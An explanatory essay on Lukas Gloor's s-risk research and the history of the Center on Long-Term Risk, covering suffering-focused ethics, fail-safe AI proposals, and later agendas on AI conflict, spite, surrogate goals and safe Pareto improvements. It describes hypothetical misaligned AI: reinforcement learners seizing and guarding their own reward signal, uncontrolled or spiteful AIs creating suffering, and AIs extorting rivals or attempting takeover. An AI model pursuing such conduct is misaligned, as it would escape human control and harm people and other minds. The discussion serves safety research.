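# Lukas Gloor's influence on s-risk research and the Center on Long-Term Risk

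## Gloor, the Foundational Research Institute and the meaning of s-risk

Lukas Gloor is a researcher and essayist who writes about ethics and the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI). He helped develop the idea of an "s-risk" (short for "suffering risk"), which is roughly a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. His main texts on the subject, published between 2016 and 2018, came from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a think tank that looked for ways to reduce suffering in the far future. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020.

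FRI developed within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many of them think the far future matters most, because far more beings may live then than live now, and they have usually worried about human extinction. Gloor and his colleagues worried that humanity or its machines might instead survive, spread through space and create more suffering there than has ever existed on Earth.

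### From Tomasik's essays to the Center on Long-Term Risk

That worry is older than FRI, and much of it goes back to Brian Tomasik, who put his essays on utilitarianism online in June 2006, at 19. He then thought that creating new happy beings was a moral priority. He recounts in the site's *history of this website* that he changed his mind during that year because he had come to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences such as torture. In 2008 he gave the site its present title, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*.

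Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, asked whether colonising space would raise or lower total suffering. He thought settlers might raise it by spreading wild animals to other planets, by running simulations so detailed that the creatures in them could feel, or by relying on "suffering subroutines", software that resembles the pain systems of brains closely enough for us to say that it suffers. Without counting happiness, he estimated a probability of about 70% that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented.

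One reply is that aliens might colonise the same region if humans do not, and might be crueller than humans. Tomasik tested this with a small model. He gave alien colonisation a value of −1 and colonisation guided by human values −0.5, assuming that humans are kinder than the average alien. But humans might lose control of colonisation from Earth, for example to a rogue AI, in which case it would also score −1. With an even chance of that, the expected value of colonising is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75. The expected value of not colonising is −1 multiplied by the probability that aliens come instead, so colonising is better only if that probability exceeds 75%. Tomasik found it hard to be so confident about aliens. However, he had chosen the inputs only for illustration, and he remained unsure whether colonisation from Earth would be good or bad on balance.

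He thought that people who want to reduce suffering would almost certainly lose if they tried to stop it, and that they could get more by letting others pursue their spacefaring goals in return for safeguards. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, illustrated the reasoning with an invented conflict between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who would remove most wildlife to end its suffering. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. If the welfarists instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, each side might get 60 for certain.

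The deal works because both sides satisfy their strongest wishes first. It fails for anyone whose returns increase with scale. If value grows with the square of resources, half the resources bring only a quarter of the value, so a coin toss for all of them is the better bet. Tomasik also conceded that power, not fairness, would decide how the sides split the gains.

Tomasik wrote the essay on compromise in July 2013, the month FRI began, and describes himself as one of the people who helped start it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work in 2013, and expenses in 2014 were $28,422. Two Swiss groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out FRI's activities in 2015. Their successor, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), then ran FRI as one of its projects.

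Gloor's main texts date from this period. In September 2016 he and David Althaus published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that defined s-risks. A footnote credits Tomasik with essentially coining the term. The same year Gloor wrote a report in favour of "fail-safe" AI work, which aims to reduce the suffering that results if control of an AI fails. *Tranquilism* (2017), which the Center lists under his name alone, describes a theory of value on which an experience is good if nothing in it bothers the person who has it, and pleasure matters only as a means to that. With Kaj Sotala, another FRI researcher, he wrote *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), a journal article on how very capable AI could produce or prevent s-risks. In 2018 he wrote a long essay on which causes deserve priority if preventing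 bad outcomes comes first.

In 2018, EAF stopped building an effective altruism community in the German-speaking countries. It then moved to London, hired Jesse Clifton as research director and published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems. On 6 March 2020 it dropped FRI's name. Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that the old name sounded grandiose for such a small group and that British law protects the word "institute". The staff kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and EAF ceased operations in 2025.

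The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now works on worst-case risks from advanced AI, particularly harmful character traits in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. On CLR's *About us* page, the staff still name reducing involuntary suffering as their primary ethical focus, within a "commonsensical value pluralism".

### Suffering-focused, downside-focused and upside-focused views

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses "suffering-focused ethics" as an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and notes that most of these views also give weight to other things. For example, someone who values knowledge and friendship but thinks that relieving agony takes priority over both holds such a view.

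A moral theory alone does not determine what to work on, so in the 2018 essay Gloor introduced two terms that classify value systems by the priorities they lead to in practice. A value system is downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, acting on it mainly means making bad outcomes less likely. People who care how individuals fare but see little importance in adding happy new ones usually hold downside-focused views. A value system is upside-focused if acting on it mainly means making very good futures more likely. One example is the view that a vast, flourishing civilisation should exist for as long as possible.

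The terms describe the priorities that follow from a view given the facts, so a view can be downside-focused without giving suffering more weight than happiness in principle. For example, someone might weigh a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness equally. If a year's work could either prevent ten units of suffering or create one unit of happiness, that person should spend the year preventing suffering, and their view is downside-focused. If the work could instead prevent one unit of suffering or create ten units of happiness, the same values would make their view upside-focused.

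Gloor's own example was concern for people who already exist. He thought this concern would normally lead to preventing harm, but could become upside-focused if those people could realistically live enormously long and happy lives. He admitted that the empirical questions are often too hard for a confident classification.

He did list the commitments that may lead to downside-focused priorities:

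- tranquilism;
- "negative-leaning" forms of hedonism, on which pleasure is good and pain is bad but pain weighs more;
- prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to those who are worst off, and egalitarianism about welfare;
- antifrustrationism, on which a frustrated preference is bad while a satisfied one is no better than never having had the preference;
- views with an asymmetry about new people, for instance that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better;
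- views that look beyond welfare and put the prevention of suffering, or of rights violations, first or near the centre of what is good.

Gloor suggested that a negative-leaning view is downside-focused, roughly, if preventing extreme suffering counts much more than creating optimised happiness, say 100 or maybe 1,000 times as much. At lower ratios, the view's priorities are less clear and depend on its other details.

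These figures are less certain than they look because, as Gloor pointed out, there seems to be no uniquely correct way to measure happiness against suffering. The relevant comparison for the far future is between the worst possible suffering and the best possible happiness, and presumably nobody has felt either. Many people would agree that suffering is the stronger of the two within human biology, but evolution may explain that. Selection pressure was plausibly stronger against animals that could give themselves endless pleasure than against those that could give themselves endless pain, so much greater pleasures may be possible than anyone has yet had. Others think that suffering is stronger by nature and that no technology will change this. Anyone convinced by the evolutionary explanation has less reason to accept a ratio in the hundreds.

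### How the definition of s-risk changed

In the original version of their essay, Althaus and Gloor defined s-risks as events that would cause astronomical suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Max Daniel used almost the same words when he presented the idea on FRI's behalf at an effective altruism conference in Boston, speaking of severe suffering on a cosmic scale (Daniel 2017, *S-risks*). A clear example is a civilisation that filled whole star systems with computers running miserable simulated minds.

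But the comparison with past suffering produces some odd results. Suppose humanity settles billions of planets, and life on each is about as good and bad as life on Earth today. This future would count as an s-risk because total suffering would vastly exceed all suffering in history, although many people would find it tolerable or even good.

After the research agenda on cooperation and conflict came out at the end of 2019, the staff adopted a new definition. S-risks are now risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. The comparison includes only suffering that our actions can affect, because otherwise vast suffering in places nobody can ever reach would make everything within reach look negligible.

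The new standard depends on one's forecasts. Those billions of second Earths count as an s-risk if nothing much worse is likely, but may not count if far worse futures have a fair probability. Gloor accepted this in a later revision of his 2018 essay, where he considered a civilisation that stays on Earth but uses all the energy it can get to run digital minds. He wrote that whether their suffering would amount to an s-risk depends on how likely the scenarios are that would dwarf it. So two people can agree on every detail of a possible future and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk. That seems an acceptable drawback if the concept is meant to direct effort, but it makes the term awkward as a label for kinds of future.

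### S-risk and extinction

Under either definition, an s-risk can occur in a mostly happy future, because the criterion is the amount of suffering rather than its share. Althaus and Gloor imagined an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only one being in ten billion would be unhappy, but there would be more than a million billion unhappy beings for every human alive today. Gloor later gave the less extreme example of an astronomically large population in which 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly.

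If humanity goes extinct and leaves an empty universe, an enormous amount of potential happiness never comes about, but no new suffering does either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers extinction and anything else that permanently and drastically reduces the potential of intelligent life from Earth. Althaus and Gloor objected that this groups futures full of suffering with futures that have nobody in them.

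Some outcomes fall under both concepts, such as an uncontrolled AI that wipes out humanity and then creates suffering minds for its own purposes. Daniel went further in the 2017 talk, presenting s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, the worst in both how many beings they affect and how severely. A note from June 2019 qualifies this with the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Anyone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard such a universe as fulfilling humanity's potential, and on that view it contains an s-risk without being an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks no future with severe suffering could fulfil our potential will say that every s-risk is an existential risk.

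The distinction matters in practice because preventing extinction makes every kind of future more likely, including the bad ones. Althaus and Gloor compared it to buying lottery tickets over the possible futures. By their rule, preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering is higher than the ratio at which that person would trade one for the other. Someone who gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness should therefore favor preventing extinction if the expected ratio is a million to one, a figure some prominent effective altruists had given Althaus and Gloor in private, but not if it is a hundred to one.

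Althaus and Gloor agreed that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering, plausibly much more, but thought a ratio of a million to one was far too high. They also thought a typical future was less likely to be positive than the average suggests, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but immense scenarios. Even so, they urged people who prioritize reducing suffering to cooperate with those working to prevent extinction, and to complement that work by addressing what could go wrong if humanity survives.

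## Gloor's case for preventing the worst AI outcomes first

Gloor's argument for working on the worst futures starts from their scale. In the 2018 essay he imagined two kinds of future, each with a probability of 10%. In one, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it does today, with poverty, disease and factory farms. In the other, intelligent life from Earth colonises space, and the result is suffering on a cosmic scale with little or no happiness. He then compared turning every Earthbound future into a paradise with making the catastrophic futures slightly less likely.

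Gloor did not say how much worse the catastrophic futures would be, so suppose that each contains a million times as much suffering as an Earthbound one. If an Earthbound future contains 1 unit of suffering, perfecting all Earthbound futures prevents 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units in expectation. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 9% prevents 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 units, or 100,000 times as much. The one-point reduction prevents more suffering as long as a catastrophic future contains more than about ten times the suffering of an Earthbound one.

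The argument is more vulnerable on two other points. It requires that catastrophic futures be reasonably likely and that someone be able to make them less so. Gloor argued that there are many separate routes to such a future. Each may be improbable, but people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many improbable things will happen. History also shows many causes of mass suffering, such as hatred of outsiders, indifference to farmed animals and economic competition that nobody can leave without losing out. He was not much reassured by the absence of a third world war. If the severity of disasters follows a power law, a few rare ones cause most of the harm, so decades without one are weak evidence about the risk.

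One objection to this case is that people want the future to go well and nobody wants it to go badly for its own sake. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) accepted that people have these motives, but pointed out that good intentions and better technology had not prevented factory farming. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

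In 2018 Gloor guessed that near-ideal futures were about 40 times less likely than futures in which space colonisation leads to much less happiness. His own hunch was closer to 100 times, but he moderated it because other people were more optimistic. Most of those less happy futures are not hellish, though. He thought futures as bad as the one in his example were very rare, and he later told a reader that extremely good outcomes seemed much more likely than extremely bad ones, because a future civilisation would aim for the good ones. So his case depends more on how bad the worst futures would be than on how likely they are.

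### Three ways AI could go badly wrong

Gloor concentrated on AI because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might control the future for millions or even billions of years. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to colonise space, where most of the resources are. Gloor (2016) noted in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that many things have to go right for such an AI to bring about a utopia. The right people have to build it first, know how to give it values, have a satisfactory description of those values, and avoid many technical errors that are hard to anticipate. He thought avoiding the worst failures would be easier than getting all of this right.

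He divided the bad outcomes into three types:

- A controlled AI has exactly the goals its makers wanted, but the goals are bad. For example, the makers might tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there, and some of those people would enjoy hurting others.
- A near miss comes from careful designers who almost succeed. They might try to describe beings like us and the conditions in which such beings thrive, but make a mistake, so that the conditions are miserable. The AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with unhappy creatures.
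- An uncontrolled AI has goals that nobody intended and that probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. It might still create suffering minds as a means to its ends, for instance by simulating the evolution of life on Earth in the kind of detail that had worried Tomasik.

An AI that almost shares our values may be worse than one indifferent to them, because it has a reason to create minds and may create them in terrible conditions. Sotala and Gloor took an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI represents what humans value as a quantity V and tries to maximise it. A small error, such as a flipped sign, could make it maximise −V and produce whatever people most want to avoid.

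How much suffering an uncontrolled AI would cause depends largely on whether the tools it builds can suffer. Sotala and Gloor argued that because pain evolved, it may be the simplest way to steer behaviour, so an AI might build workers that feel it. They also drew on a psychological theory that positive emotions mainly help individuals build skills and resources. An AI in full control of its workers might have little use for this and leave happiness out. But if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, most useful software may never suffer. Nobody has settled that question, so the size of this risk is very uncertain.

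If an uncontrolled AI causes suffering mainly through its tools, the amount of suffering depends on how many resources it can spare for them. When an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, every simulation it runs uses matter and energy that could have become paperclips. An AI whose goal is only to keep a single paperclip safe needs almost no resources for the goal itself, so it can use whole galaxies for defences, scientific research and simulations of possible alien rivals, even if each of these makes the paperclip only slightly safer. Gloor credited this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman and concluded that an AI with easily satisfied goals may cause more suffering than a maximiser.

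One complication he noted is that such an AI may also be easier to bargain with, and might agree to help a maximiser in return for some benefit. The argument also assumes that the extra computation would be capable of suffering. A maximiser would also need a great many workers, at least while expanding.

### Proposals for safer failures

Some of Gloor's proposals concern the order in which researchers solve safety problems. Under "differential progress", they would compare methods of giving an AI values by how bad the result would be if each failed at its weakest point, then work on the one least likely to end terribly. They would also try to solve the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that further progress in safety was less likely to produce an AI that is almost right.

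He also wanted safety work on the AI designs whose failures would be worst. His main example was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain as much reward as possible. A very capable system of this kind might seize control of its own reward signal and guard it indefinitely, like the AI with the single paperclip. After DeepMind's successes, he thought that the first superintelligence might well have this design. Someone who only wants to prevent the worst outcomes needs less control over an AI than someone who wants a utopia, so they can work on designs that others would dismiss as too hard to control. Gloor added that this work must not speed up AI development.

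Other proposals are for the case where control fails anyway. A backup goal is a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one does not pass certain safety checks. The difficulty is to choose checks that people with different values can accept, and to make sure that the backup takes over at the right moment. Sotala and Gloor pointed out a further problem. If the backup goal is to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering in order to extort concessions. (CLR researchers later proposed "surrogate goals" to draw such threats away from what an agent really cares about.)

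A dummy goal is for early experiments by researchers who do not expect their system to become dangerous. It should be easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress towards general intelligence, and harmless enough to give a decent outcome if the system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Both backup and dummy goals require programmers to specify an AI's goal explicitly. Today's language models acquire their behaviour through training, so neither applies to them directly.

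Yudkowsky's own remedy for the flipped sign is never to give an AI a complete representation of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out which outcomes people would consider worse than death. Sotala and Gloor recommended further research on this idea, and Gloor agreed in the 2018 essay that early and possibly flawed AI systems should not try to capture human values in full.

Gloor credited Tomasik with the central idea of the 2016 report, and thanked Max Daniel and Caspar Oesterheld, another researcher in the group, for contributing ideas and scenarios. He wrote that FRI had not concentrated on fail-safe measures sooner because it had been "too focused" on whether AI safety as a whole was good for people who want to reduce suffering. By 2016 he thought this question might matter less, because people can choose among the many kinds of AI safety work. The report's original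 subtitle suggested that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention".

### Alignment work and other extinction risks

Gloor returned to the general question in 2018, asking whether a downside-focused altruist should support AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Success would prevent most of the suffering an indifferent AI might cause. An AI that cared about suffering would run fewer or less detailed simulations, and would accept slightly less efficient workers if they were happier. But partial success could produce near misses.

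Suppose alignment work changes the outcome in 100 possible futures that would otherwise contain an ordinary uncontrolled AI. In 99 of them the AI is safe and causes no suffering, and in one it is a near miss. Total suffering falls only if that near miss is less than 100 times as bad as an ordinary failure. Gloor expected most near misses to contain about as much suffering as ordinary failures, but thought that a few could be far worse. An AI that fully shares human values also creates a risk, because a rival could try to make it surrender by threatening to do things that people find terrible.

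Gloor judged alignment work roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to these dangers, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid the worst outcomes. He favoured methods that leave time to notice mistakes, such as building AI systems that let people correct them, or starting with a limited AI that helps prevent an arms race. He also strongly recommended work on AI policy, because careful and cooperative development seemed good from every perspective.

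Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote a later introduction to s-risks, said its authors' best guess was that near misses are significantly less likely than other s-risks of comparable scale. That weakens the main objection to alignment work. Gloor, however, has become less sure of its overall effect, writing that it is hard to tell whether additional alignment work raises or lowers s-risks, partly because companies would try to align their AI anyway. He also thinks the answer matters little, since work aimed directly at s-risks should have a larger effect and people can combine the two. He has urged alignment researchers to look for opportunities to work directly on s-risks because they understand AI systems better than most s-risk researchers do.

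An uncontrolled AI might destroy humanity and then colonise space for its own purposes, so preventing this may also prevent a great deal of suffering. If a pandemic or nuclear war killed everyone, however, nobody from Earth would colonise space. On a purely downside-focused view, preventing such a catastrophe therefore has a drawback, since humanity might go on to colonise space and cause suffering there.

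But most such catastrophes would leave survivors. After talking to people who had studied the subject, Gloor guessed that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe had an 80–93% chance of only delaying space colonisation. The civilisation that eventually colonised space might have worse values or more dangerous politics than ours.

With these figures, whether preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering depends on a fairly small difference between our civilisation and a rebuilt one. Suppose our civilisation will colonise space if it avoids the catastrophe. If the chance of recovery is 93%, expected suffering after the catastrophe is 0.93 times what a rebuilt civilisation would cause. Prevention therefore reduces expected suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation would cause more than 1 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.08, times as much suffering as ours. With an 80% chance of recovery, the threshold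 is 1.25 times.

Gloor thought it more likely than not that a rebuilt civilisation would do worse than ours, but tentatively judged that this did not outweigh the other considerations. He called reducing these risks unpromising, and possibly harmful, from a downside-focused perspective alone. He told a reader that he felt least knowledgeable about this part of the essay.

### Moral uncertainty and moral cooperation

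Gloor did not advise anyone to act on that perspective alone. Many people who have thought hard about population ethics, the ethics of creating new lives, remain unsure whether to hold a downside-focused or an upside-focused view. They could decide by imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to how plausible they find it. Such a parliament would probably support careful AI safety work, international cooperation, better institutions and concern for nonhuman minds, because these are good by both kinds of view. It might also vote to prevent pandemics if this helped upside-focused goals much more than it harmed downside-focused ones. Gloor gave some weight to the argument that humanity should survive first and settle its values later, but less than many effective altruists did.

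Moral cooperation means giving extra weight to projects that other people's value systems favour, and less to projects that harm those value systems. It matters even to people who have no doubts about their own values. Gloor found support for it in common sense, Kantian ethics and the kind of gains from trade that Tomasik had described. He wrote that because hardly anyone welcomes extinction, downside-focused altruists should not make it more likely, and that working to prevent it could be part of a fair compromise.

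Gloor gave a reader an example of why sabotaging projects that help humanity survive would be a bad idea. In it, two people think that creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but one is optimistic about the future and the other is pessimistic. If the pessimist were right to sabotage such projects, the two would have to fight each other even though they value exactly the same things.

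Cooperation also affects how to solve a problem. If one specific fault caused the suffering in Gloor's mostly happy future where 1% suffer greatly, nearly every value system would favour repairing the fault, but very few would favour preventing the whole future along with its happiness. In the 2016 report, Gloor imagined an AI whose goal is to create as much happiness as possible. He suggested that it might avoid most of the suffering caused by its workers and simulations by giving up no more than, say, 15% of the happiness. People who prioritise reducing suffering would gain a great deal from that, and everyone else would keep most of what they wanted.

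Sotala and Gloor argued that people with other values also have reasons to prevent s-risks. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering equally, might accept a period in which most lives are unhappy if enough happy lives follow, but would want to avoid a future in which unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all of time. If a project would reduce s-risks but make extinction more likely, or the reverse, Sotala and Gloor recommended looking for one without that trade-off.

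Gloor later gave cooperation a stronger role. In *Population ethics without axiology* (2022), he rejected the idea of an objective theory of what is good in itself and divided ethics into two parts. "Minimal morality", which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", requires everyone to respect other people's goals. "Ambitious morality" is for those who want to do the most altruistic thing they can, and they may reasonably disagree about what that is. Some will want to create happy lives and others to prevent miserable ones, but neither group may violate minimal morality. So nobody may bring about the extinction of people who want to live, even to prevent future suffering. In 2018 he had already described morality as a mixture of duties to others and care for them, but he had treated cooperation mostly as a factor in choosing projects, while the later framework also makes it a limit on what altruists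 may do.

### Cooperating with distant agents

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gave a more speculative reason to cooperate. Gloor (2017) explained Oesterheld's argument more briefly in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*.

It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Suppose each player can produce either 1 unit of what they value or 3 units of what the other player values. Each gets 1 if both are selfish and 3 if both help. If only one helps, the selfish player gets 4 and the helper gets nothing.

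Now suppose the players reason in almost exactly the same way. They will then almost certainly make the same choice, so realistically either both get 1 or both get 3. Each player should therefore help, even if they can never communicate. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this way of thinking "superrationality".

Oesterheld applied it to a universe or multiverse so large that it contains many civilisations we can never reach. Some of their inhabitants probably reason as we do but have different values. If we decide to help other value systems, that is evidence that these agents will too, and some of them will be in a position to promote what we value. Each agent helps whichever values it can benefit most, so the agents we help need not be the ones who help us.

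We cannot observe what distant agents value, so Gloor suggested treating the value systems on Earth as a sample. In practice, the argument is therefore mostly a reason to be very cooperative with people here. Oesterheld also concluded that we should encourage moral reflection and make sure our descendants, who will know more, continue the cooperation.

The argument depends on several disputed assumptions. Many decision theorists think a choice should depend only on what it causes, and our choices cannot cause anything in places we can never reach. The argument also requires agents who reason like us but value different things. One reader objected that the genes and experiences that shape a person's reasoning also shape their values, so we might mostly be cooperating with agents who already agree with us. And if the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinite amounts of good and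 bad, which makes it hard to say how any action improves the total. Gloor acknowledged the problem of infinity and said it was "far from clear" whether the idea should guide anyone's actions.

In 2017 Gloor presented the idea that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now calls "evidential cooperation in large worlds" as a reason to be "maximally" cooperative. He has since written that it better supports an undemanding form of cooperation, because people are too uncertain about the gains from trade to pursue every one. CLR's *Overview* of the topic states that it is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

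## How CLR and Tobias Baumann developed the ideas

After 2018, other people continued the s-risk programme. CLR narrowed it to conflict between AI systems and later to malicious traits in them. Tobias Baumann, who has written about s-risks since 2017, treated AI as one concern among several and gave more attention to politics and social values.

Baumann (2017) distinguished "incidental" from "agential" s-risks. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way of doing something happens to involve a lot of suffering, as factory farming does. An agential s-risk arises when someone wants to cause harm, out of sadism or as part of a conflict. Much of what Gloor described in 2016, such as suffering workers and simulations, was incidental, whereas CLR's main agendas are about agential risks.

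### From conflict to malicious traits

Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out a programme for preventing disastrous failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems, including war and extortion. AI might change bargaining because machines may be able to bind themselves to a course of action, modify their own goals and inspect each other's workings. These abilities could help them keep agreements but also start a "commitment race", in which each side rushes to bind itself first. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

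Clifton wrote that Gloor's notes "contributed substantially" to the agenda's section on strategy and governance, and thanked him for comments, though the reference list includes none of Gloor's essays. The same section includes the question of whether a misaligned AI would more likely be a near miss or something far from human goals. That distinction was central to Gloor's 2016 report, but Clifton did not say which passages came from the notes.

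In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton asked which forms of misalignment would be especially bad, and how far people could prevent them even if they failed to align an AI with their intentions. They defined spite as a preference for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Suppose each side loses 20 units in a war, and a spiteful AI counts every unit its rival loses as a gain of 1.5. The AI then values the war at −20 + 30 = 10, so it no longer has the usual reason to avoid it. Their question is very close to the one behind Gloor's fail-safe report, but this does not show that they took it from him.

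CLR's focus moved from conflict to character traits in stages. Its measurement agenda of June 2024 still focused mainly on suffering that AI systems might deliberately create during conflict. CLR's *2025 Plans* listed three candidates for the main research programme: the personas of language models, the behaviour of several AI systems in long interactions, and AI assistance with strategy research. CLR chose personas for its experiments and kept a separate conceptual agenda on bargaining.

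Niels Warncke explained the choice in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026). CLR now also considers AI systems that might want to create suffering outside any conflict, so sadism and punitiveness matter as well as spite. If AI is misaligned, Warncke would prefer it to be indifferent to us rather than malicious, and to stay out of space. This again closely resembles Gloor's fail-safe idea, but Warncke does not name him.

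People outside CLR have had similar ideas. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes steering flawed training towards a fairly harmless desire for reward, because other misaligned motives would be much more dangerous. "Fail-safe" is an ordinary engineering term, so the shared wording is weak evidence of influence.

### Surrogate goals

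The other 2026 agenda grew out of surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful. Suppose an AI looks after a group of people, and a rival threatens to hurt them unless the AI hands over some resources. The AI counts the harm as a loss of 100. Its designers also build it to count something meaningless, such as the deletion of a file of random numbers, as a loss of 101. The rival now has slightly more leverage if it threatens the file instead of the people. The AI concedes about as often as before, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt.

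In Clifton's version, the threatener has a reason to threaten the surrogate goal because it loses less by carrying out that threat. If the target gives in to either threat, the target loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out a threat against what the target truly values, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. If the threat is against the surrogate goal instead, the threatener loses only 1.9 and the target loses nothing it truly values. The threatener therefore does equally well with either threat if the target gives in, and slightly better with the surrogate threat if the target refuses.

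Suppose the target refuses one threat in five. Without the surrogate goal, the target's expected payoff is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6, and the threatener's is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6. With the surrogate goal, the target's expected payoff is −4 and the threatener's is 3.62. Both do better, but the target gets nearly all of the benefit.

This works only if the threatener believes the AI really minds losing the surrogate. The AI must also be about as willing to concede as before. The threatener will go back to real threats if the AI cares too little about the surrogate, and the AI will attract more threats if it cares too much. Clifton also saw a risk that the AI would adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Each would have to be a slightly better target than the last, so the AI might end up giving away much more than with one surrogate.

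According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named the idea and published the first post about it in 2017. Oesterheld later developed a more general, formal version with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea, and Clifton pointed out that in 1990 Werner Raub had already discussed changing one's preferences to get better outcomes for everyone. Gloor is not among those credited, although he and Sotala warned in 2017 that an AI's concern about suffering could invite extortion.

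### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied players who have representatives play a game for them without knowing how the representatives will play it. The players can instruct their representatives to play a different game, and in some cases can be sure that everyone will do at least as well as in the original game.

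DiGiovanni gave a broader definition in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. Let **p** be the list of strategies the agents will follow, and let **f** be a way of changing any such list. Then **f** is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every agent does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**, for every **p** in the range considered. It is "safe" because nobody has to know in advance which strategies the agents would have used.

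A surrogate goal is one example, at least approximately. Another is simulated conflict, which Clifton took from the political scientist Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 100 to each, the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting. The expected value of war is 60 − 20 = 40 for the first country and 40 − 20 = 20 for the second. If they instead let a simulator they both trust draw the winner with the same odds, the expected values rise to 60 and 40. This works only if they agree on the odds and the loser honours the result.

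Neither side needs to lower its demands. In DiGiovanni's example, one AI demands half of the influence over a successor's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could agree beforehand that if bargaining fails, each may try to take over without using the device. That outcome would still be terrible, but better than what would otherwise have happened.

SPIs do not require agents to agree on a fair division or weaken their bargaining positions, two common difficulties in preventing conflict. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early decisions could make this impossible.

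For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war between AI systems then killed all humans, the AI could never get permission to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggested an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. AI systems might also make commitments too early. Two systems could each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before learning that the other had done the same.

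An agent might also have the option of using an SPI and refuse it. If conflict becomes less costly, the other side may make higher demands, rather as an insured driver may take more risks. DiGiovanni considers two safeguards against this:

- "Participation independence" means that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other had refused the SPI.
- "Foreknowledge independence" means that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other was going to refuse. Baumann's notion of "threatener-neutrality" helped inspire this condition.

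An agent that demands 60% whatever the other agent does satisfies the first condition. It violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that already counts the surrogate as a loss has a reason to keep its demands moderate.

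DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé have proved that under certain conditions each agent prefers to use an SPI. The result guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent could do better without another doing worse. But the proof assumes that agents make their commitments independently, can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different ones, and do not expect to be punished by those who refuse to use an SPI. Nobody knows how well these assumptions will fit real AI systems.

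CLR wants AI companies to keep the option of SPIs open, and has begun to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule them out. DiGiovanni reports that models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs. Progress is slow because very few people work on the subject, as CLR acknowledges in its *Summer Update 2026*.

### Experiments on model personas

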